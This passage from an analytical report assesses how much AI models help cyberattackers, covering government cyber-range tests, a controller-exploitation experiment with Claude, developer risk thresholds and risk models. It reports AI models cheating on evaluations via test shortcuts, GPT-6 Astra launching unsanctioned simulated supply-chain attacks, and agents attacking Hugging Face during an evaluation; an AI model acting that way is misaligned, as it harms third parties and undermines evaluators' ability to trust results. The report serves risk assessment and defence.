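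Ten runs are too few to rank these models with much confidence. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten runs, and 26 to 88 per cent for six. The true difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore be smaller than the difference shown in the table.

A small improvement in reliability at each step can also double how often a model completes a long chain of steps, without the model learning any new kind of attack. If a model has to complete 32 steps in order and has the same independent chance of success at each, it needs a 96.3 per cent chance per step to finish 30 per cent of the time, and a 98.4 per cent chance to finish 60 per cent of the time.

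Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, completed the office range three months after AISI reported the first success. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in July and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. This matters for low-tier attackers because Moonshot later released the model's weights, whereas Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos Preview. On Zhang's scale, a downloaded model is a General asset, and an approved customer's access to a restricted model is a Privileged one.

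On a different set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits, while the leading American models achieved 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Where models failed on Cooling Tower

In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of Cooling Tower. AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily make the model bad at attacking operational technology (OT). The failure is almost no evidence of its OT ability either way, because the model never reached the OT. The intruder at the Monterrey utility also failed before he reached the OT, so his case leaves the same question open.

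The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in three of its ten attempts, which shows that a model could complete the OT steps of this range as well as the IT steps. AISI doesn't say where the other seven attempts stopped, so it is unclear whether the OT steps were harder for the model than the IT steps. If all seven stopped in the IT part, the model completed the OT steps every time it reached them. AISI could settle this by publishing the last step that each run completed.

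Even when a model completes a run, it is hard to tell whether it could control a real plant. A simulated process responds as programmed, while a real one also has worn valves, undocumented repairs and night-shift staff. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model needed knowledge of the industrial process or only had to send commands to a controller it had reached, because they don't know how much engineering the seven steps require.

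In July, AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds a shortcut through the test software may get credit for an attack it didn't carry out, so evaluators have to review what the model did as well as count its steps. None of AISI's posts up to 26 October 2026 has a newer Cooling Tower result in its title or summary.

### Missing defenders and token budgets

AISI gives the model a starting point inside the network and tells it to attack. Nobody monitors the network, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Both ranges therefore make attacks look easier than they would be against a company with a security team. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access.

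Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing and ending an attack at each of the 32 steps. The attack would then have a 19 per cent chance (0.95³²) of going unnoticed throughout. A model that completes 60 per cent of runs on a range without defenders would complete about 12 per cent with them. A small waterworks where one person looks after all the computers may be closer to the range without defenders.

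The models were still making progress when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that they would get further with more. The scores therefore understate what an attacker with a larger budget could do, though they overstate what an attacker who can't afford that many tokens could do.

At an illustrative price of $5 per million tokens, one full run would cost $500. An OC1 amateur on RAND's scale, with at most $1,000, could pay for two. If each run had an independent 60 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). The price of a run would not stop even this attacker, so his main obstacles would be gaining access to the network and obtaining a model that capable.

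AISI uses a much smaller budget, 2.5 million tokens, to compare models over time on a set of shorter tasks. It estimates the length of the longest task, measured in the time a human expert would need, that each model completes 80 per cent of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In February, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. Within the small budget, Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and did so every time. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are too high for it to estimate this length.

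A large token budget would probably help a model less on a monitored network than on an undefended range, because each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. On an undefended range, the model can use extra tokens to try one route after another, and the only cost is money. AISI is planning ranges with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks, which would test this prediction.

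### Claude and a real industrial controller

The security company Forescout has tested Claude on a physical programmable logic controller (PLC) rather than a simulated range. Cybersecurity Dive covered the work on 1 September 2026. Forescout's researchers already had a working attack on one model of controller made by the German company WAGO, based on a flaw they had discovered. They tested whether Claude could adapt the attack to run their own code on a similar model.

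The researchers supplied most of what an attacker would need. They gave Claude the earlier attack to work from, the new controller's software, professional tools for analysing it, and the controller itself to practise on. A researcher who knew the flaw could also tell Claude when it was on the wrong track.

Claude needed the researchers' help to get its code running on the controller. Working with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers managed to crash the controller, but in one session the model misread the relevant code and produced an attack that didn't work. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6, pointed it to the part of the software containing the flaw and told it to ask for help when unsure. Claude and the researcher then analysed the code together until Claude worked out why its attempts kept failing. Once its code ran on the controller, Claude wrote two harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes.

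The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in model fees. Forescout's figure leaves out the earlier sessions, so the whole project took longer than the eight hours Cybersecurity Dive gives as the total, and presumably cost more.

The researchers then asked Claude to turn the result into a tool for controlling the device remotely. One of Claude's attempts permanently destroyed the controller. That outcome might suit a saboteur, but a spy would lose access and alert the owner. Staff at the Polish heating plant reloaded their controllers from backups, but a backup can't restore a controller that no longer works. An attacker with only one controller for rehearsal would also have had nothing left to test on.

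Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring uplift on OT, and the uplift seems to have been zero or negative. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could have adapted the attack faster and more cheaply without AI, and without breaking the controller. This is the company's judgement, since it made no direct comparison. The test also didn't measure uplift for beginners, who would gain more from Claude's explanations but couldn't have given Claude the corrections it needed. Daniel dos Santos of Forescout told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

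Forescout worries more about attacks that need less human work. A human researcher can also adapt an attack to several devices in parallel, but AI could reduce the work needed for each further adaptation across many related controllers, allowing attacks on a larger scale. For now, Forescout thinks attackers have easier options, and the lockouts at American waterworks in July support that view.

An attacker who can run code on a controller must also do more to control the physical process. In earlier work, Forescout showed how an attacker could use the same flaw as part of an attack to override a movable bridge's safety system. The attack took substantial expertise, and Claude's test included no bridge, pump or other machinery.

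### Why a model's score is not uplift

Testing whether a model can complete a range by itself measures the model's capability. To find the marginal uplift, an evaluator also needs to know what a given attacker would have achieved without it. Suppose that a model working alone has a 60 per cent chance of completing The Last Ones. A beginner who would have no chance without it gains 60 percentage points by starting the agent and leaving it to work. A professional team that would succeed 90 per cent of the time without AI would lower its chances by leaving everything to the agent, though it might save a couple of days.

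The randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues measured uplift directly. Its challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but not OT. A search turned up no similar trial on OT tasks. Help Net Security calls the results of the NeuroGrid contest possibly the largest "controlled dataset" of their kind, but teams chose whether to use AI, so the contest was not a randomised trial.

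In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40 per cent of those, or about one in five of all participants with AI, had to follow up at least three times. Some people will give up at that point. An evaluator who tests the model alone, with its safeguards switched off, will miss this form of protection.

The coding agent in the retest by Sperisen and colleagues solved all of the trial's challenges, but the models were newer than those in the trial and carried out the attack themselves instead of answering a person's questions. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from removing the human. One model also continued from where an earlier one had stopped on the same target, which saved time and money. Real attackers could do the same on a system that its owners had only partly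 cleaned up after a break-in.

Each test gives the attacker something that he would otherwise have to find, buy or learn.

| Test | Access supplied | Tools and money supplied | Knowledge supplied | Attacker it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A starting point inside a small network | Hacking tools, up to 100 million tokens | A clear goal | Anyone with a way in and a very good model |
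| Cooling Tower | A starting point inside a small network | Up to 100 million tokens | A clear goal | The same person, aiming at an industrial process |
| Forescout's controller test | A controller on the researchers' own bench | A working attack on a similar device, analysis tools, over $500 of AI use | A specialist's guidance throughout | A skilled team with its own equipment |
| Trial by Aguirre and colleagues | Vulnerable computers | AI models from 2025, for half the participants | Whatever participants already knew | Novices and technical people who aren't hacking experts |
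| Retest by Sperisen and colleagues | The same computers | Claude Code, under $20 in total | Almost none | Anyone who can install a coding agent |

Neither industrial test compares human attackers with different skills, because Cooling Tower had no human attacker and the Forescout test had only one, an expert. A trial could fill this gap by having network intruders and plant engineers attack the same simulated waterworks, some with AI and some without. It would also test the model alone. The researchers would score whether each participant had the intended effect on the water. If AI helped the intruders much more than the engineers, it would be supplying process knowledge, and if it helped the engineers more, it would mainly be supplying hacking skill.

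### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI has to turn test results of this sort into a decision about what to release. Its Preparedness Framework, in the version of April 2025, sets two thresholds for cyberattack:

- A model is **High** if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
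- A model is **Critical** if, given suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

Unlike Magic's policy, which specifies a student with $1 million, these definitions describe the model and give almost no detail about the attacker. The Critical definition does, however, imply an attacker who supplies only a goal and leaves the rest to the model. That person could be at the lowest level in every row of Zhang's grid, as long as he can use the model. OpenAI's framework warns that lone actors could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

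A complete run on AISI's ranges doesn't meet the hardened-target requirement in either definition, because the ranges are vulnerable by design. The thresholds also don't include a minimum level of protection for a "hardened" system, so OpenAI has to judge what qualifies.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described the step as a precaution. On 7 August, it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach Critical, and on 1 September it made Astra the first model classed as Critical. A developer that applies labels as a precaution may raise one before it has proof. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence is from the label alone.

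In simulations, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) puts the rate at 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The rate depends on both whether the model can complete such an attack and whether it will try without being asked. It is weak evidence on whether Astra can break into hardened systems, since the targets were simulated.

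Nobody in those runs wanted the attack, which complicates the idea of an attacker. The same thing happened outside a simulation in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part. Because Hugging Face had people defending it, the incident is better evidence about protected systems than a test on a range with no defenders. But running hundreds of agents at once takes the computing resources of a large AI company, which puts this "attacker" near the top of Zhang's scale for assets.

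The lone actor in OpenAI's definition would have much less to work with. OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks. The actor would need to get past those refusals, obtain a tester's access or wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities. The wait may be short. In July, AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

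## Risk models that turn attacker tiers into numbers

OpenAI's High and Critical labels describe what an AI model can do, not how much damage attackers would cause with it. Murray and colleagues built nine risk models that estimate this damage as an expected loss in dollars per year, by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. In this section, "access", "control" and "scale" refer to the target, as in this report's extension of Zhang's taxonomy.

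### From a tier to a chain of steps

Each model specifies an attacker tier on RAND's scale, a type of target and a method of attack. The nine scenarios range from an OC1 amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to an OC5 operation that steals aerospace designs. Two scenarios end in physical disruption. In both, an OC4 attacker enters an electric utility through its office network and cuts off customers' power. Murray and colleagues left out combinations they considered unrealistic, including hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure.

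To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as getting in or moving between machines. A tactic counts as a step only if failing at it would end the attack. For each step, an expert estimates the chance of success given success at the step before:

P(attack) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁)

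The pumping station example used the same multiplication for its three steps but assumed that they were independent. Here the expert can take into account that people who got past one step are probably better than average at the next. The model still treats each step as either a success or a failure, so an intruder who gets in but leaves traces counts the same as one who leaves none.

The calculation accounts for AI using two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. For example, the experts estimate how likely an OC3 group would be to get into a small firm's network with a model that can solve a given task. The results cover three cases: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and a hypothetical AI that can solve the hardest tasks chosen from both benchmarks.

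### Ransomware against small firms

Murray and colleagues give a full set of figures for one example scenario, in which OC3 groups steal and encrypt the data of firms with 75 to 250 employees and demand a ransom.

| Factor | Without AI, best estimate | With AI of October 2025, most likely value | With AI, 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups making such attacks | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
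| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.4 to 15% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $279,000 to $1.8 million |
| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 12 to 63% |
| Ransom, if the victim pays | $550,000 | $627,000 | $192,000 to $1.1 million |

Without AI, the average damage per successful attack is about $0.8 million, so the expected loss is:

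10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

These baseline figures come from security companies, government agencies and police, mostly from the two or three years before the study, and one expert reviewed them. The sources differ a good deal, especially on the average ransom. As a check, Murray and colleagues calculated that each group of ten attackers would take about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs, and found this plausible.

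The figures with AI come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues prompted to answer as five different security experts. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing 100,000 random combinations from the resulting ranges. The most likely total was $103 million a year. At first sight, AI seems to add almost nothing to the total and to cut the attackers' chance of success by three quarters.

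The columns measure different things, so both impressions are wrong. The baseline total multiplies the best estimates for each factor, whereas the AI total is the peak of a distribution with a long tail of high values. When uncertain factors are multiplied, the most likely total can be far below the product of their most likely values. The 1.6 per cent may also include the step of getting the victim to pay, which the 6.4 per cent leaves out.

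A fairer comparison multiplies the most likely values in both cases. With AI, this gives a success rate of about 11 per cent for the technical steps and, when all the factors are included, a loss of about $260 million a year, two and a half times the baseline. The chance of success grows most, by a factor of 1.7, while the other factors grow by 7 to 20 per cent each. This is a rough calculation from the published values. Murray and colleagues compare the means of whole distributions, which give more weight to the long tail in the number of groups.

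The uncertainty is much larger than this uplift. With AI, the 5th percentile of the annual loss is $9 million and the 95th is $1.7 billion, roughly 200 times as much.

### How far one factor moves the answer

In the baseline, each group accounts for about $10 million of losses a year. If only the number of groups changed, from the bottom to the top of the table's range, the annual loss would rise from about $40 million to $590 million.

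Nine human experts also estimated this scenario and disagreed about the number of groups. Some pointed out that the hardest barrier for newcomers isn't technical. Most ransomware crews rent their tools from a larger criminal operation, and one of these, LockBit, required new partners to deposit one bitcoin. AI can't supply the deposit or a reputation. Others expected newcomers to use old ransomware code without joining an operation, which drew the objection that victims have little reason to pay a gang they have never heard of.

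Improving a single step has a smaller effect. In the baseline, attackers have an 80 per cent chance of completing the last technical step, which is encrypting the data and disabling the backups. If AI made that step certain, the annual loss would rise by a quarter, to $128 million. Making a step certain multiplies the annual loss by 1/*p*, where *p* is the step's original probability of success, so AI adds most at the steps where attackers usually fail. This arithmetic also sets a ceiling, as it did for the beginner at the pumping station. Even if every step were certain, the annual loss could not exceed $1.6 billion without more groups, more attempts or more damage per attack.

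### Two electric utilities

The infrastructure scenarios differ mainly in size. The smaller utility serves about 500,000 customers, and the attack cuts off tens of thousands of them for hours or days. The larger serves seven to nine million, and about a million lose power, with direct losses in the billions of dollars. In both cases, the attacker is a state that wants to be able to cause an outage in a future crisis but doesn't want to provoke full-scale retaliation.

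Murray and colleagues plot the results for these scenarios but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from any of the nine. In the plots, better AI increases the number of attackers targeting the large utility relative to the small one, especially once AI can solve the hardest benchmark tasks. Successful attacks on the large utility increase less than those on the small one, so AI seems to make the large target more tempting without making it as much easier to damage. The simulated experts thought that the AI of October 2025 couldn't help much with sophisticated attacks on the large utility, but that an AI able to solve the hardest tasks probably could. Models have progressed since then, so the second case may now be the better guide.

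The pattern is reversed in the two ransomware scenarios, where AI adds groups that attack small firms but hardly any that attack large ones.

Murray and colleagues compare the logarithms of the increases to find which factor contributes most, so a factor that doubles counts twice as much as one that grows by 41 per cent. No single factor contributes most in all nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts explained partly by the risk of arrest and a lack of infrastructure to launch more attacks.

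The utility models have no separate factor for process knowledge. The 14 tactics come from the part of MITRE's catalogue that covers ordinary business computers, which groups everything an attacker finally does to the victim under a single tactic called "impact". An expert who estimates that step for a power grid has to combine sending a command with knowing what the command will do. Attackers have often managed to send commands but failed to predict their effects, so splitting these into two steps would make the estimates easier to check.

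### A loss every fifty years

Ransomware attacks are common enough to count. The baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, so errors in it should show up fairly soon. The same formula behaves quite differently for sabotage of a large utility because such attacks are so rare.

Suppose, with invented figures, that ten state groups each attack a large utility once every five years, with a 1 per cent chance of success and $5 billion of damage. The expected loss is:

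10 × 0.2 × 0.01 × $5 billion = $100 million a year

This expected loss is almost the same as for ransomware, but it comes from one disaster about every fifty years. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 82 per cent. If the true risk were ten times lower, that probability would be 98 per cent. An analyst therefore can't use a quiet decade to determine whether the expected loss is $100 million or $10 million.

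The average also hides the timing of attacks. A state with access to a grid may do nothing for years and then attack several utilities in the first week of a war. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such extremes hard to estimate, and they suggest modelling them separately.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they began calculating the chance of reactor accidents that had never happened. They could estimate it from records of how often pumps and valves failed. But records of failed attacks on utilities are scarce, because attackers rarely publish them and victims often keep quiet. Unlike equipment, attackers also change their methods when a defence works.

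### The price of an attack

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) examines where AI could sharply reduce the resources an attack requires. This approach avoids having to estimate how many attackers there are or how much damage they do. Some phases of an attack, such as finding an unknown flaw, have traditionally taken so much time and skill that only well-funded groups could manage them. If AI makes such a phase much faster and easier, many more people may be able to carry out the attack.

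The method has four stages. Rodriguez and colleagues first collected seven typical kinds of attack, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then used incident data and expert interviews to find the bottleneck phases, which attackers find hardest. Evaluators next design tests to measure how much time, skill or effort a model saves in those phases, then combine the savings into a score for the model. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of attacks instead of groceries, which they would update as attackers change their habits.

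Costs add up across phases, so the total can't fall below the cost of the most expensive phase. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sabotaging a utility takes $400,000 to get into the office network, $300,000 to get from there to the control systems, and $800,000 to learn the process and rehearse. The total is $1.5 million, more than an OC3 group's budget of $1 million. If AI cuts the cost of getting into the office network by 90 per cent, the attack still costs $1.14 million. If it also cuts the cost of reaching the control systems by 80 per cent, the total falls to $900,000, and an OC3 group can afford an attack that used to require an OC4 budget. But if learning the process and rehearsing cost $1.2 million, savings on access alone could not bring the attack within an OC3 budget.

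The comparison with budgets shows when an attack moves down a tier, which a fixed scenario doesn't do well. It doesn't show whether the attack would work, because a group can spend $900,000 and still fail. The framework's seven kinds of attack include phishing, malware and denial of service, but none aims to control a physical process, so it would need new cases before anyone used it for waterworks.

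Its test results are now out of date. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including 4 of 28 rated medium and 1 of 12 rated hard. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also found that AI evaluations paid too little attention to reconnaissance and to staying hidden in a network. That criticism still applies, since AISI's two ranges have no defenders to hide from.

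### Adding points to rank accounts

Anthropic needs to decide which of its misbehaving users are most dangerous, often before anyone knows whether they have done damage. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, describe its method, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). Each account gets up to 100 points:

- Threat earns up to 35 points, for clear intent, technical skill, links to known attackers and attempts to avoid detection.
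- Vulnerability also earns up to 35. It refers to how far the model could enable the harm and how the user reached the model, with agentic coding tools and programmatic access scoring highest.
- Impact earns up to 30, for the actual or potential consequences of the AI's part in the operation.

Suppose account A belongs to a determined attacker who gets a lot of help from the model but has had almost no effect so far, while account B is middling in every respect. The scores are invented. The last column is the product of the three components, each divided by its maximum.

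| | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 30 | 30 | 3 | 63 | 7% |
| Account B | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 22% |

Adding the components puts A slightly ahead of B, while multiplying them makes B's score three times as high as A's. In a product, one component near zero makes the whole score low, which is how the risk models limit it. In a sum, an attacker who scores zero for impact loses only 30 points and can still score 70.

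That would be a serious fault in a forecast of damage, because an attacker who can't affect anything does no harm, however clever and determined, but it is often an advantage for an investigator. Anthropic sees what a user types but may not see the victim, so a low impact score could mean that the attack failed, that it hasn't started, or that nobody has noticed it. Account A deserves a look in all three cases, but multiplication would push it down the list because evidence of impact is missing.

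ARiES points also have no natural unit. A score of 80 doesn't mean twice the harm of a score of 40, and adding up the scores of a thousand accounts doesn't give an expected loss. A team can still use the ARiES sum to decide which account to investigate next, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs the product, despite its uncertainty.

Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second. They concede that better detection may explain part of the rise. Better models may also explain part of it, because the score depends partly on what the model can enable. The same user could therefore score higher after a model upgrade.

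Accounts that used AI inside networks they had already entered were the most likely to receive high risk scores. The 54 that used it to move from one machine to another averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts. Difficulty moving through a network is more likely to stop an attacker than a lack of techniques. GTG-1002, the espionage group, scored the full 100 but used 30 techniques, no more than several low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its AI agents linked the stages of the attack. All the recorded techniques come from MITRE's lists for business computers and mobile devices, so the data contain little about attacks on industrial machinery.

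### Where to draw the line

A risk estimate helps a developer or regulator only if they know what level is too high. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, 2026) compares developers' existing thresholds and finds that they mostly describe what a model can do, although Meta's describe outcomes such as large-scale fraud. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be clear, based on evidence and practical to apply, and to include numbers so that people can see when a model is getting close. They offer a way to build such thresholds but do not propose a definitive one.

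They recommend Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues also use. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which depend on which. When new evidence arrives about one of them, the network updates the others. Suppose analysts start with a 10 per cent probability that a new model would let an OC3 group carry out an attack that used to take OC4 resources. The model then passes a test that 80 per cent of such dangerous models would pass, but only 20 per cent of the others. The probability rises to:

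(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 per cent

A second, independent test with the same error rates would raise the probability to 64 per cent. But models that pass one hacking benchmark tend to pass similar ones, so the second result usually adds less. A network can account for this correlation, whereas a checklist would count two passes as separate warnings.

Whether a rule permits an AI model depends as much on the statistic it uses as on the limit it sets. In the ransomware scenario with AI, a rule that the most likely loss must stay below $500 million a year would permit the model, because that loss is $103 million. A rule allowing no more than a 5 per cent chance of losses above $1 billion would block it, because the 95th percentile is $1.7 billion. Choosing whether to limit losses in a typical year or a bad one is a policy decision that risk modelling can't settle.

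Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing, where there is plenty of evidence about volume, targeting and countermeasures. A network for power grid sabotage would have the same structure but much weaker data, so the result would mostly reflect the probabilities the analysts started with.

### Experts and the models that stand in for them

Much of this evidence is expert opinion. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine estimated the ransomware factors, discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again. One expert gave a figure a third of the baseline for a factor that AI was supposed to increase, and seems to have ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The experts agreed much less about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

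For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used only the simulated experts, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The ransomware scenario used both simulated and human experts. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. These gaps multiply too, and the increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times that calculated from the simulated ones. The utility results may therefore be too low, although nobody knows whether the human estimates were right.

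Two scenarios, OC5 espionage and ransomware against large firms, even suggest that the AI of October 2025 reduced the risk. The simulated experts did say that unreliable tools could get in a skilled attacker's way. But part of the decline comes from how they expressed their uncertainty. The models calculate the mean of a quantity as:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert thinks AI raises the most likely number slightly, to 11, but gives a narrower range of 5 to 17. The mean is then 11, less than half the baseline mean, even though the expert predicted more attackers. Murray and colleagues identify such narrower ranges as a cause of the declines, so the declines should not be taken as evidence that AI hinders spies.

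Using benchmark results in the estimates also takes some guesswork. The best AI system Murray and colleagues found for BountyBench had solved five tasks of widely varying difficulty. To fit it into the model, they added up the tasks' difficulty rankings and treated the system as able to solve the easiest 14.

ARiES relies on similar judgements. Claude grades each user's technical skill from their prompts and use of tools, and automated classifiers supply part of the impact score. Guru and colleagues removed the skill grade to test whether it was determining the results. The six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the full ranking hardly changed. This shows that the ranking is stable, but showing that high-scoring accounts did more damage would require finding out what happened to the victims.

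### When AI moves an attacker up a tier

All the risk models start from a tier, but AI may change which attackers belong to it. A scenario for OC3 groups can account for newcomers only by raising the number of attackers. If the newcomers are weaker than the established groups, they also lower the average chance of success.

Suppose AI adds ten new groups to the ten in the ransomware baseline, each making 200 attempts a year with a 1 per cent chance of success. Successful attacks rise 16 per cent, from 128 to 148 a year, but the average success rate falls from 6.4 to 3.7 per cent. A defender who watched only that rate would conclude that AI had made attackers less capable. Separating established groups from newcomers would avoid this mistake but double the number of estimates the experts have to make.

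A baseline of zero causes more trouble, because the analyst has nothing to multiply and has to guess the new number outright. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. Their own list leaves out amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic. The lockouts at American waterworks in July 2026 make that choice look doubtful. The attackers may have worked for a state, but locking operators out of exposed controllers took very little skill.

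Anthropic's data suggest that tiers based on skill are already becoming less predictive. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an account's technical skill and the rest of its score, so skill accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation. They also saw more users of low and medium skill working inside live networks. The sample includes only users banned from Claude, so it leaves out attackers who were too skilled to need Claude or careful enough to escape notice. Skill may matter more among attackers in general than among those Anthropic caught.

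Rodriguez and colleagues can track an attacker's rise through the tiers more easily because they estimate the cost of the attack and don't need to assign the attacker to a tier first. But the most expensive phase of an attack can change. Once AI lowers the cost of getting in, the most expensive phase may be learning how the plant works. Tests designed around the old bottleneck will then keep measuring savings that no longer determine who can afford the attack.
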